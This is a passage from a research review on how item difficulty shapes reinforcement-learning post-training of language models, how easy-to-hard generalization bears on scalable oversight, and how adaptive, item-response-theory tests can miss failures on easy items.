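This *teacher-guided curriculum* used only 128 of the unsolved problems. The model averaged 47.3% over nine tests, compared with 44.3% after GRPO on all 2,000 problems for the same number of steps. The gain was larger when the model had many attempts. On 90 AIME problems, it solved 70% at least once in 256 attempts, compared with 60% for GRPO. But the method needs a stronger model, which the developer of the strongest model doesn't have.

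Hints also create a mismatch, since the training rewards success with help that users won't provide. Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Context GRPO*, correct for this by weighting each hinted attempt according to how probable it would have been without the hint. In a simplified version of the method, if the model solves a problem with probability $p$ unaided and $q$ with the hint, the average weights are

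$$\frac{p}{q} \text{ for correct attempts} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{1-p}{1-q} \text{ for wrong ones.}$$

When the model succeeds on $p = 1\%$ of unaided attempts and $q = 50\%$ of hinted ones, correct hinted attempts get an average weight of 0.02 and wrong ones 1.98. This keeps training from rewarding the model for copying the hint, but it also limits what the model can learn from it. If the model could never solve the problem unaided, $p$ is 0 and its correct hinted attempts get zero weight. The correction suits problems that the model can solve unaided, but only rarely, and the success rate alone doesn't identify those.

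With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the corrected method beat plain GRPO by an average of 3.9 percentage points on mathematics tests. Agrawal and colleagues found that models with 3 and 1.5 billion parameters did worse with uncorrected hints than with no hints. Zhu and Han's results are partly consistent with this. Their smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, averaged 30.6% when trained with a fixed mixture of hint levels, slightly below the 31.3% it reached with plain GRPO. When the hints were gradually withdrawn, it averaged 34.0% without any correction. Small models can apparently benefit from hints if they also get enough practice without them.

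Some methods need neither a human solution nor a teacher. In *Do Not Step Into the Same River Twice*, Tang, Huang and colleagues (2025) collect the model's wrong answers to an unsolved problem and ask it to try again while avoiding them. With Qwen3-8B-Base, this beat GRPO by an average of 5.0 points over six mathematics tests. Guo and colleagues start from a failed attempt and adjust the model's internal representation of the first 80% of that attempt until the correct answer becomes more probable. The model then finishes the attempt, and they keep the result if it reaches the correct answer. Trained this way on the full DAPO set, the same model averaged 35.8% on four tests, compared with 32.8% for GRPO.

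Both methods depend heavily on the answer key. If the key is wrong, Tang and colleagues' list of answers to avoid may include the right one, and Guo and colleagues' procedure will search for reasoning that leads to a false answer. Partial credit requires a way to score incomplete work. Programming problems come with test cases that can do this, but most mathematics problems have only a final answer.

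### Items dropped as already solved

A model with a true success rate of 90% on an item will get eight out of eight attempts right 43% of the time, so a perfect score doesn't prove that it has mastered the item. A developer who removes the item after a perfect score may be ending training on something the model still gets wrong one time in ten. The model may also get worse at the item later, because training on other items keeps changing the same parameters.

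Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain*, studied this in a model that answers questions about images. They returned items with perfect scores to training and found that 269 of 1,275 reviews (21%) contained both right and wrong attempts. Forgetting could explain this, but if the model had a constant 97% chance of answering each item correctly, about 22% of reviews with eight attempts would be mixed anyway. The finding shows that the success rate was high but below 100%, and doesn't establish whether it had declined.

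A more informative experiment by Qin and colleagues compared reviewing the same items immediately with reviewing them after a delay of 5 to 40 steps. The longer the delay, the further the items still awaiting review fell behind the reviewed ones in the share solved on all 16 attempts. Part of this gap must come from the early group's extra practice, so it doesn't measure forgetting alone.

When Qin and colleagues used about 2% of the training items for review, without adding any attempts, the average score on eight tests rose from 60.3% to 64.1% with plain GRPO and from 61.0% to 64.5% with dynamic sampling, which drops all-correct groups. Repeating randomly chosen earlier items instead, solved or not, raised plain GRPO's score to 62.9%. Most of the gain therefore came from seeing items again, and a smaller part from tracking which solved items the model no longer solved reliably.

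In *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of training order. They saved the correct attempts from GRPO runs and trained fresh copies of the starting model to imitate them, either in the original order or shuffled. They measured forgetting as the gap between a model's best success rate on each item and its final one. The original order led to more forgetting in all six combinations of model and subject. For Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics, the average gap was 7.9 percentage points in the original order and 3.6 after shuffling. Since the attempts were identical, the order must be responsible for the difference. In reinforcement learning, that order follows the model's changing success rates.

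A model can also forget how to solve items it once solved, so its success rate on them falls back to zero. Shen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on arithmetic puzzles in which letters stand for digits. Under plain GRPO, progress largely stopped within 150 steps. The model had forgotten how to solve some puzzles, and the share of groups with both correct and incorrect attempts fell to zero. When the researchers saved earlier correct attempts and mixed them into training, the final success rate was 58.6% instead of 31.8%.

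There is still little evidence that dropping solved items is harmful in itself. Shen and colleagues found similar forgetting when they kept the all-correct groups in their imitation experiment, so losing these groups can't be the only cause. Neither study compares keeping solved items with removing them permanently, as ZAYA1-8B's filtering between stages does. The largest models in both studies have about 8 billion parameters, and larger models may forget less.

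### Staying with easy kinds of example

Self-paced learning carries a related risk. It selects examples by loss alone, and examples of a common, easy kind tend to have low losses together. They can fill the early rounds while the model sees almost nothing else. Jiang, Meng and colleagues (2014), in *Self-Paced Learning with Diversity*, proposed dividing the examples into groups and adding a bonus for choosing from many of them. For each group, the bonus is a constant $\gamma$ times the square root of the number of examples chosen. The square root rises quickly at first and then more slowly, so the first example from a new group earns more than another from a familiar one. The algorithm keeps the $i$-th easiest example in a group if its loss is below

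$$\lambda + \gamma\left(\sqrt{i} - \sqrt{i-1}\right)$$

where $\lambda$ is the threshold that would apply without the bonus. In this invented example, the ordinary method has a threshold of 1.0, and the diversity method has $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 1$:

| Example | Loss | Ordinary method | Threshold with diversity | Diversity method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra 1 | 0.3 | Keep | 1.50 | Keep |
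| Algebra 2 | 0.6 | Keep | 0.91 | Keep |
| Algebra 3 | 0.8 | Keep | 0.82 | Keep |
| Algebra 4 | 0.9 | Keep | 0.77 | Leave out |
| Picture 1 | 1.3 | Leave out | 1.50 | Keep |
| Picture 2 | 1.4 | Leave out | 0.91 | Leave out |

Both methods keep four examples, but only the diversity method includes a picture. Using that method requires knowing which examples belong together, and the losses don't contain that information.

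Researchers have measured a different kind of narrowing in RLVR by comparing how often a model succeeds in a single attempt with its *coverage*, the share of problems it solves at least once in many attempts. In Shen and colleagues' experiments on mathematics and programming, plain reinforcement learning raised single-attempt success but reduced coverage below that of the starting model. In Zhu and colleagues' results on Math-Beyond, a set of hard problems, GRPO raised single-attempt success from 4.3% to 13.4%, while coverage with 256 attempts fell from 39.8% to 33.7%.

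The loss doesn't always happen. On AIME 2025, GRPO raised the same model's coverage from 40.0% to 46.7%, and in Zhu and Han's experiment coverage rose slightly, from 57.8% to 60.0%. These figures don't sort problems by kind, so they can't show whether a filter based on success rates gradually leaves out geometry, say, or questions about pictures. Developers could easily check this by labelling their items by kind and counting how many of each pass the filter as training goes on.

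## Does training at one level of difficulty help at another?

A model that never trains on certain items may still learn to solve them by practising on others. People who supervise AI systems are counting on this, because they can't check answers to tasks that are too hard for them. Even doctoral students and people with doctorates can be wrong up to 40% of the time on sufficiently specialised physics problems, according to Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*. *Scalable oversight* is the problem of giving a model good training signals when its answers are hard to assess. One proposed solution relies on *easy-to-hard generalization*, in which people train the model on tasks they can check and hope the improvement carries over to tasks they can't.

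For this purpose, "easy" has to mean easy for people. If a model solves a task every time but nobody can tell that the answer is right, the task is no use to an overseer. (Strictly, the task has to be easy to check, which isn't quite the same as easy to solve. A finished sudoku takes far less time to check than to produce. Most studies measure only how hard a task is to solve.)

### Encouraging results from 2024

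Hase and colleagues gave one copy of a model easy examples and another copy hard examples, then tested both on hard questions. They measured how much of the benefit of hard examples the easy ones provided:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{easy} - \text{untrained}}{\text{hard} - \text{untrained}}$$

Each term is an accuracy on the hard questions. If the untrained model scores 50%, the model given hard examples scores 60%, and the model given easy examples scores 58%, the easy examples have recovered 80% of the gap.

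Hase and colleagues mainly tested the base version of Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, which was trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. In the main experiments, the "training" consisted of eight or ten examples placed in the prompt. The researchers used six human measures of difficulty, including school grade, expert ratings and the number of steps in a solution.

| Questions | Human measure | Gap recovered | 95% margin (percentage points) |
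|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | School grade | 96% | ±10 |
| ARC | Expert rating | 98% | ±36 |
| ARC | Kind of thinking required | 100% | ±20 |
| MMLU (science and mathematics) | High school or college | 97% | ±59 |
| GSM8K | Steps in the solution | 79% | ±60 |
| StrategyQA (yes-or-no trivia) | Steps in the solution | 72% | ±93 |

The evidence is good for ARC and school grade but much weaker for MMLU and StrategyQA, where the recovery isn't statistically distinguishable from zero at the usual threshold. The margins of error are wide partly because the formula divides by a small number. On the MMLU questions, ten examples of mixed difficulty raised accuracy only from 48% to 57%.

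Recovery also fell as the examples got easier. On college questions, it was 97% with high-school examples, 74% with eighth-grade examples and 57% with third-grade examples. The eighth-grade and third-grade examples came from ARC instead of MMLU, so a change of subject or style may explain some of the decline.

Eight examples raised accuracy on GSM8K from 5% to 56%, though so few can't teach a model much mathematics. Hase and colleagues conclude that easy examples bring out knowledge the model already has. This is useful to an overseer, especially since easy examples are cheaper. When the researchers assumed hard examples cost twice as much, spending the same budget on easy ones gave better results on hard questions more often than not. But the experiment doesn't show that easy tasks can teach a skill the model lacks.

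In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) tried to transfer the ability to judge answers. They trained a *reward model*, which scores another model's solutions, on the three easier levels of the MATH competition problems. They then used it on the two harder levels, reasoning that a solution is easier to evaluate than to write.

The reward model worked well for choosing among finished solutions. With a 34-billion-parameter model, votes weighted by its scores reached 52.5% on 500 test problems, with 1,024 solutions per problem. Plain majority votes over 256 solutions reached at most 46.0% for models trained on easy problems. Weighted voting had a larger advantage on the harder levels. In programming, a reward model trained only on introductory problems raised the share of interview-level problems solved from 3.3% with one attempt to 10.7% with the best of 16.

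The results were weaker when Sun and colleagues used the reward model in reinforcement learning. Their best 7-billion-parameter model scored 34.0% on the same 500 problems, compared with 33.0% for an earlier model trained on all levels. Compared with fine-tuning alone, accuracy rose from 44.1% to 53.8% on the easy problems but only from 14.9% to 16.0% on the hard ones, or about three more problems solved. Reinforcement learning on easy problems without the reward model reached 15.3% on the hard problems. Most of the improvement over fine-tuning therefore came from the easy problems.

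### Narrower gains with finer levels

Ding, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Easy2Hard-Bench*, divided training problems into seven bins ordered by difficulty. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo separately on each bin and on a random mixture of the same size. They estimated difficulty from students' results for competition mathematics and from the results of thousands of models for GSM8K. On both datasets, training on a single bin had the greatest advantage over the mixture when the test problems were about as hard as the training problems. Training on harder bins carried over poorly. Because the comparison is with the mixture, not with the model before fine-tuning, a poor result doesn't mean that training did harm.

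Kordi and colleagues did compare their fine-tuned models with untrained ones. They sorted the items of six tests by pooled model difficulty and cut each test into ten bins, with about 76 items per bin in the smallest test and 1,203 in the largest. They fine-tuned seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on one bin at a time and tested each model on the other nine.

Gains were largest in neighbouring bins and shrank with distance. After training on the easiest bin of MMLU-Pro, the largest model did well on nearby bins, but its results quickly got worse in the harder half. On BBH, training on the hardest bins left the same model worse at easy questions than before training. GSM8K was a partial exception. The Qwen models improved moderately across levels there, but the Llama models mostly didn't. On ARC, training on any bin made almost no difference.

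A score below the untrained baseline may have causes other than difficulty. When Kordi and colleagues fine-tuned on MATH's own answers or solutions, every model got significantly worse. They replaced these solutions with correct ones written by Qwen and Llama models. This suggests that an unfamiliar style of solution can lower accuracy by itself. Small bins also make individual results noisy. With 76 items, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of almost six percentage points.

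### Reinforcement learning on the hardest items

Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025), in *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, asked which tenth of a training set a developer should choose for GRPO. They ranked items by the model's own success rate and tested the trained models on new items of all difficulties. These are the gains on GSM8K in percentage points:

| Model | Easiest tenth | Middle tenth | Hardest tenth | Random tenth |
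|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3.5 | 26.7 | 34.2 | 29.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 8.3 | 24.3 | 39.4 | 34.9 |
| Phi-4 | 14.9 | 28.5 | 37.3 | 36.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.5 | 39.4 | 40.3 | 39.4 |

Training on the hardest items always gave the best results, but training on a random selection came within five points. The main lesson is to avoid items the model has already mastered, because GRPO learns by comparing attempts at the same item and gets no signal when all of them are right. For Qwen3-4B, 34% of training steps on the hardest items had both right and wrong attempts, compared with 4% on the easiest. Llama was weaker to begin with, so it learned something even from its easiest items.

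The gains are suspiciously large. A 39-point gain means Qwen3-14B scored at most 61% before training, which is low for such a model on school word problems. Some of the "hardest" items may have been ones it answered correctly but in the wrong format. Pikus and colleagues also report that results on AIME 2025, a much harder test, improved only after training on the hardest items, but the improvement was one question out of 15.

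Later studies disagree about which difficulty level is best for training. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) split tasks by one model's success rate. Training on hard tasks generally gave larger gains, by 8.7 points for a 3-billion-parameter model in a simulated household. In another environment, easy tasks did slightly better than hard ones, and easy tasks followed by hard ones did better than either alone. In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026), training on medium problems gave the best results on medium and hard tests, while training on hard problems was slow because the model rarely solved them. These results are compatible if the studies use "hard" differently, for items the model solves occasionally or for items it almost never solves.

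### Why the studies disagree

The studies differ in several ways at once:

| Study | Whose difficulty | Levels | Training | Most useful training items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hase and colleagues | People, and small models | 2 or 3 | Examples in the prompt or light fine-tuning | Easy ones nearly as good as hard |
| Sun and colleagues | People | 2 | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Easy ones, with small gains on hard tests |
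| Ding and colleagues | People or many models | 7 | Fine-tuning | Those as hard as the test |
| Kordi and colleagues | Many models | 10 | Fine-tuning | Those about as hard as the test |
| Pikus and colleagues | The model in training | 3 | Reinforcement learning | The hardest |

Kordi and colleagues suggest that earlier work overestimated generalization partly because it used human measures of difficulty. If humans and models rank items in nearly unrelated orders, a set of "easy" items includes many that are hard for models, so training on it covers the whole range. This is plausible, but it can't be the full explanation. Hase and colleagues also measured difficulty by the losses of four small models, and easy examples still recovered most of the gap. Ding and colleagues found narrow gains on competition problems even though their measure of difficulty came from students.

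Kordi and colleagues also point to their finer bins, since a two-way split puts very similar items in different groups. That objection applies to the split between high-school and college questions, but not to the model-based measure, for which Hase and colleagues compared roughly the easiest 30% of items with the hardest 30% and left out the middle. That comparison corresponds to training on Kordi and colleagues' three easiest bins and testing on their three hardest, where their results would predict little benefit.

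The amount of training and how gains are measured probably matter as much. Hase and colleagues started from a base model and either gave it a few examples or fine-tuned it with about 12 small updates. Kordi and colleagues started from models that could already follow instructions and trained all their parameters, making about 750 updates for the largest bins. A few examples can bring out skills a model already has at every level of difficulty, while hundreds of updates can fit it to the particular items it trains on.

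The two teams also report different quantities. Hase and colleagues' ratio is near 100% whenever easy and hard examples help equally, even if neither helps much. So on ARC, their finding that both helped about equally is compatible with Kordi and colleagues' finding that no bin helped much.

The training algorithm seems to matter too. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) compared training methods on the same kind of problem, defining difficulty by the size of the graph representing it. After training on small instances, models improved on larger ones under every method except plain fine-tuning, and GRPO did best. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) found that fine-tuning a vision model on hard images raised accuracy on similar images by 7 points but lowered it by 14 points on images in other styles. Training on images of medium difficulty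 brought gains without that loss. The study suggests that reinforcement learning generalizes better partly because it automatically favours items of medium difficulty. Kordi and colleagues tested only fine-tuning, so their results may not apply to models trained mainly by reinforcement learning.

Training on a mixture of difficulty levels is often safer than training on any single level. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) studied a method in which a teacher model guides a student model's own attempts. Very easy and very hard problems could both be useful, but training on either extreme alone generally gave worse results than training on a more varied set.

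### What model-defined levels can't settle

Kordi and colleagues' result looks like bad news for overseers, but it concerns a different division of tasks. They sorted items by how well models do on them, whereas an overseer has to sort tasks by whether people can check them. What their result implies for oversight depends on how the two divisions overlap. Suppose that people can check 100 of 200 items:

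| | Unrelated: easy for models | Unrelated: hard for models | Closely related: easy for models | Closely related: hard for models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People can check | 50 | 50 | 90 | 10 |
| People can't check | 50 | 50 | 10 | 90 |

Suppose also that training helps only with items of similar model difficulty, an exaggerated version of what Kordi and colleagues found. The overseer can train only on items in the top row. If the two divisions are unrelated, every item in the bottom row has 50 training items that match it, so training could help with all of them. If the divisions are closely related, most of the items that people can't check are hard for models, and only 10 training items match those. Whether the finding about training is encouraging therefore depends on how closely the two divisions are related.

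On existing tests, human and model difficulty are only weakly correlated, which suggests that the two are largely unrelated. But all of those test items have known answers, and the relationship might be quite different for tasks that nobody can check. Even if the two are unrelated, a model trained on checkable tasks might still fail on uncheckable ones, because these may need knowledge or methods that the checkable tasks don't involve.

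The two divisions can differ widely. In the MATH experiment, all ten of Kordi and colleagues' bins come from the hardest of the five human levels, so Sun and colleagues would have called them all hard. Poor transfer between those bins is therefore no evidence about transfer from the lower levels to the top one. Similarly, the GSM8K items that Pikus and colleagues call hardest are school word problems that most adults could check. An overseer could follow their advice and still train only on checkable tasks, by choosing ones that are easy for people and hard for the model.

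Studies that use human difficulty are closer to the overseer's problem, but they also need an answer key to measure success. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not extend to questions people can hardly answer, such as unsolved scientific ones.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, argue that the usual test data make such methods look too reliable. In one experiment, they trained a linear probe on simple statements about which of two numbers is larger, then used it to pick the correct solution of two to a school mathematics problem. They also tested methods that use no labels. Performance dropped when the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random. When the task was to judge whether political statements were true, most methods instead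 picked up the statements' political leaning. No method was reliable across the tests, and combining them helped only partly. An overseer could catch such errors on a school problem but might miss them on a task that nobody can check.

### The missing comparison

The clearest test of how much the choice of difficulty measure matters would keep the model, the items and the training method fixed and change only whose results define "easy". A brief literature search found no 2026 study that does this using people's results.

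In *What Makes a Good Curriculum?*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three models on the same 20,000 mathematics problems, changing only the order. They ranked the problems by number of reasoning steps or by the model's own success rate, and tried each ranking from easy to hard and from hard to easy. Using the better direction for each ranking, Llama 3.1 8B scored 70.9% on GSM8K with problems ordered by steps, 65.0% by success rate and 62.5% in random order. Mistral 7B also did better with steps (65.6% against 60.4%), but Gemma 3 4B did slightly worse (56.1% against 57.4%). With 512 test problems, each score has a standard error of about two points, and picking the better direction tends to inflate the scores. A larger language model, not people, counted the steps. Every model in this comparison eventually trained on all the problems, so the results don't directly show whether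 training at one level of difficulty helps at another.

Lugoloobi and colleagues measured models' success rates on competition problems that also have student-based difficulty scores, which provides the material for a better experiment. A researcher could train one copy of a model on the problems that students find easy and another on those the model solves most often, then test both on the problems that students find hardest.

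## What do adaptive tests and tests built from model failures leave out?

Developers use difficulty ratings to shorten tests as well as to choose training tasks. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) describes an AI agent that answers questions about data and whose 519-question test takes about three hours to run. An *adaptive test* is shorter because software chooses the next item based on the model's earlier answers. Other developers give every model the same items but build the test from items that earlier models got wrong. Both methods use fewer items that a model will probably get right, so developers may not notice when it gets some of those wrong.

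### How an adaptive test works

An adaptive test needs a bank of items with known difficulties, which developers usually estimate from the results of earlier models. The software starts by assuming the new model has average ability. It gives the model the most informative item, marks the answer, re-estimates the model's ability from all the answers so far, and repeats. It stops when the standard error of the ability estimate is small enough or the test reaches a set length.

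*Fisher information* measures how much one answer should sharpen the ability estimate. Under Rasch's formula, if $P$ is the model's chance of solving the item, the information is

$$I = P(1-P)$$

Foster and colleagues call this same expression learnability when they choose training items. It peaks at a success rate of one half.

| Item's difficulty | Chance of success | Information | Share of the maximum |
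|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to the model's ability | 50% | 0.250 | 100% |
| 1 logit below | 73% | 0.197 | 79% |
| 2 logits below | 88% | 0.105 | 42% |
| 3 logits below | 95% | 0.045 | 18% |
| 4 logits below | 98% | 0.018 | 7% |

An item three logits below the model's ability gives 18% as much information as one matched to that ability, so the software won't select it while matched items remain. Items that are too hard lose information at the same rate.

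Here are the first four steps of a hypothetical test. The software starts from an assumed bell curve of abilities with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. After each answer, it estimates ability as the most probable value given the answers so far.

| Step | Difficulty of the chosen item | Answer | New ability estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | Correct | 0.4 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.4 | Correct | 0.7 | 0.83 |
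| 3 | 0.7 | Wrong | 0.4 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 0.4 | Correct | 0.7 | 0.71 |

Reaching a standard error of 0.3 would take about 41 perfectly matched items, or 224 items that are three logits too easy.

When items differ in discrimination, the information becomes $a^2P(1-P)$. A matched item with $a = 2$ carries 16 times as much information as one with $a = 0.5$, so the software also tends to choose items that separate strong models sharply from weak ones.

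### What adaptive testing saves

*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on six language models at 61 to 94 points in their training. It estimated item difficulty and discrimination from the results of 102 other models. The table compares the method with ordinary accuracy on randomly chosen items, and lower numbers are better. "Rank error" is the average gap between a model's predicted and actual rank on a second test of the same ability. "Fluctuation" is how much the score varies from one point in training to the next.

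| Items per test | Rank error, random | Rank error, adaptive | Fluctuation, random | Fluctuation, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.0 | 10.1 | 29.0 | 10.7 |
| 100 | 16.9 | 8.7 | 19.8 | 6.1 |
| 500 | 9.1 | 8.3 | 10.2 | 4.9 |

On MMLU, the adaptive test beat random selection on both measures with one-fiftieth as many items. Most of the improvement in rank error came from the scoring method. When Hofmann and colleagues kept 100 random items but replaced accuracy with an ability estimate, the rank error fell from 16.9 to 10.6. Choosing the items adaptively mainly reduced the fluctuation.

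*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes ATLAS, an adaptive test calibrated on more than 3,000 finished models. ATLAS uses the three-parameter formula and picks at random among the five most informative items to avoid relying too heavily on one type. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, it needed an average of 41 items from a bank of 5,600. The errors below measure how far each short test's results differ from the full bank's.

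| Test | Items used by ATLAS | Ability error, ATLAS | Ability error, 100 random items | Accuracy error, ATLAS | Accuracy error, 100 random items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 70 | 0.155 | 0.167 | 4.8 points | 4.9 points |
| TruthfulQA | 48 | 0.064 | 0.103 | 2.3 points | 2.1 points |
| HellaSwag | 41 | 0.157 | 0.240 | 2.0 points | 2.4 points |

A random sample of 100 items estimates accuracy about as well as ATLAS does. For that purpose, ATLAS therefore saves only 30 to 59 items, compared with the thousands it saves relative to the full bank. ATLAS was also less precise with newer models. On ARC, the error in its ability estimates was 0.084 for models like those in the calibration data and 0.126 for models released later.

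*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the ranking of models on AIR-Bench 2024, a safety test, with a rank correlation above 0.90 while using 99.9% fewer items, or about six of 5,694. Six items may be enough to rank models, but they can't show which of the test's 314 risk categories a model handles badly.

### Failures on easy items

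A model's raw score on an adaptive test means little. The software aims for items that the model has an even chance of solving, so a weak model and a strong one may both get about half of their items right. She and Lin warn that the pass rate on the chosen questions need not match the pass rate on the full test. They therefore estimate the full score by adding predictions for the questions they skipped:

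$$\hat{s} = \frac{1}{N}\left(\sum_{\text{tested}} y_i + \sum_{\text{skipped}} P_i\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of questions in the full test, $y_i$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong answer, and $P_i$ is the formula's predicted chance of success. When ATLAS estimates accuracy on HellaSwag this way, about 41 of the terms are real results and more than 5,500 are predictions.

The predictions come from the estimated ability, and they assume that a model able to solve hard items will also solve easy ones. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 items in a test ask the model to count objects in a photograph. Earlier models usually solved these items, so their estimated difficulties are three logits below a new model's ability. The new model processes images differently and solves only 20% of them. An adaptive test probably won't include any counting items. The formula predicts that the model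 would solve about 48 of the 50, but it would solve only 10. The predicted overall score would be only 3.8 points too high, which looks like a normal margin of error. A random sample of 41 items would include at least one counting item 88% of the time.

The adaptive test misses this failure because the earlier models didn't share it. If they had miscounted too, the items would have a high difficulty, and the software might choose them for a strong model. But if strong models miscounted about as often as weak ones, the items would have a discrimination near zero and carry almost no information at any level of ability, so the software might still not choose them.

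Hofmann and colleagues' method avoids items that separate strong and weak models poorly. This helps exclude mislabelled items, because items with wrong answer keys often have this flaw. They report that a test of 100 MMLU items included 0.01 mislabelled items on average with their method, compared with 0.75 with random selection. But the method would also avoid a sound item with the same pattern of results, such as an easy one that strong models unexpectedly fail.

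Developers often remove easy items before the adaptive test begins. Li and colleagues discarded items that more than 95% of models solved, and items on which success was barely related to a model's total score. Spagliardi and colleagues also built fixed short tests, for which they dropped items on which models hardly differed. Dropping such items removes harmful requests that every model refuses, but also any that every model fulfils. A request that every model fulfils doesn't help to rank models, but anyone responsible for safety would urgently need to know about it.

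An ability score can also make failures on easy items look less serious. Li and colleagues describe two models that both scored 83.3% on WinoGrande. One did better on the harder items, so it must have missed more of the easy ones. ATLAS gave that model an ability of 1.2 and the other 0.6. This may be a sensible way to measure how far a model's skill extends, but someone who needs a model for simple work might prefer the one with the lower ability score.

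She and Lin's data show that developers can introduce errors by assuming that results on predictable questions will stay the same. One of their methods skipped questions that had always had the same outcome over the previous week and reused the old result. It ran 82% of the test, and its estimate of the full score was off by 0.81 percentage points on average. Running a random 77% of the questions gave an error of 0.69 points. An error of 0.81 points is about four questions, so a few of the roughly 95 skipped questions had probably changed in a typical run.

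### How educational testing deals with the problem

Exam designers use *content balancing* to make sure an adaptive test covers every subject. They fix each area's share of the test, and the software chooses the most informative items within each area. Li and colleagues recommend this for shortened tests and say their framework could support it, but the algorithm they describe has no such constraint. Balancing would guarantee some counting items, although the software would still pick those whose difficulty is closest to the model's estimated ability. Someone would also have to sort the items by content first, and with 41 items and ten areas, there would be only about four per area.

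*Person-fit statistics* show whether one test-taker's answers match the predictions for someone of that ability. A common version averages the squared surprise over $n$ items:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{(y_i-P_i)^2}{P_i(1-P_i)}$$

The result should be close to 1. A failure on an item with a 95% chance of success adds 19 to the sum, while a success adds 0.05. If a model fails five of 20 such items, the statistic is 4.8, which is a clear sign that a single ability number describes the model badly.

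But this statistic can't help much in an adaptive test. When $P_i$ is exactly one half, the term is 1 whether the answer is right or wrong, so a perfectly matched test always gives a person-fit value of 1. To detect surprising failures, the developer has to include some items that should be easy for the model. Li and colleagues check how well their formula fits the answers of the whole group of models, and they criticise the lack of such reported checks for two earlier methods. But a formula could fit a group of 3,000 models well and still fit one of them very poorly.

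Developers can also estimate several abilities for each model, since a model may be strong in algebra and weak in counting. This approach gave She and Lin their best results. With 200 of the 519 questions, its error was 1.03 percentage points, compared with 1.37 for a single ability estimate and 1.79 for randomly chosen questions. With 50 questions, the single-ability test had an error of 6.5 points, compared with 4.4 for random selection. It matched random selection only at about 75 to 100 questions.

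Hofmann and colleagues also tried estimating several abilities, but their results got worse. The number and variety of test-takers may explain the difference, since Hofmann and colleagues had only 102 models, while She and Lin had 287 earlier runs of one agent. Estimating several abilities also helps only with weaknesses that vary among the calibration systems. If none of those systems had an unusual problem with counting, the data would give no reason to estimate counting as a separate ability.

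A simpler remedy is to spread the items over the whole range of difficulty. One of Spagliardi and colleagues' fixed tests takes items in turn from each quarter of the range. She and Lin's team decided against an adaptive test. They sorted the questions by difficulty, divided them into equal groups and took the middle question from each. With 200 questions the error was 1.40 points, slightly more than for either adaptive method, but every run used the same questions and could work on them in parallel. These tests include easy items, but the difficulty ratings still come from earlier results of AI systems, so the tests may leave out some kinds of items that people would call easy.

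### Searching for items at 50%

Adaptive tests are also limited at the top of the difficulty scale. Hofmann and colleagues point out that items that no calibration model solved all get roughly the same maximum difficulty. A much stronger model would quickly reach these items, and the software would have no basis for choosing among them.

In *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026) try to solve this by generating new items. Their method, Dynamic Boundary Evaluation, searches for items that a model solves about half the time. In the instruction-following category, each item combines a writing request with up to three constraints, such as a length limit, and a program checks whether the answer meets them.

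Wang and colleagues first generated 500 items at random. Nine models with 4 to 72 billion parameters attempted each one 40 times. The researchers kept an item only if at least one of the nine had a success rate between 20% and 80%. That left 183 items, so the filter removed 63% of them. It treats some very different items alike:

| Results of the nine models | Decision |
|---|---|
| All nine always succeed | Drop |
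| All nine always fail | Drop |
| Eight always succeed and one always fails | Drop |
| Eight always fail and one succeeds half the time | Keep |

Wang and colleagues justify the filter by showing that the dropped items carry little information about ability. They mention the pattern in the third row as an advantage of their rule, because a filter based on the average success rate would keep such an item. The item does interfere with measuring ability on one scale. But for someone who plans to use the ninth model, a simple instruction that only this model fails to follow, and fails every time, may be the most useful item in the set.

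If a new model falls outside the range of the nine, software searches for items that suit it. The search rewards a success rate $p$ by

$$r = 1 - 2\,|p - 0.5|$$

so an item with a 50% success rate earns 1, while one that the model always solves or always fails earns 0. After easy items the search tends to add constraints, and after hard ones it tends to remove them. When the researchers ran it on the nine original models, stronger models got harder items, with a rank correlation of 0.97 between ability and difficulty.

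The method can extend the scale upwards, but the ability estimate depends on which items the model is given. Falcon-H1R-7B had an estimated ability of 1.38 on the 183 items, above the original range, which ended at 0.96. After the search added new items, the estimate rose to 1.76, with a stated standard error of 0.03. The estimate could move by more than ten standard errors because the standard error is calculated assuming Rasch's formula is correct. It includes the randomness in the model's answers but not the possibility that a single ability number doesn't fit the model.

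### Tests made from what models got wrong

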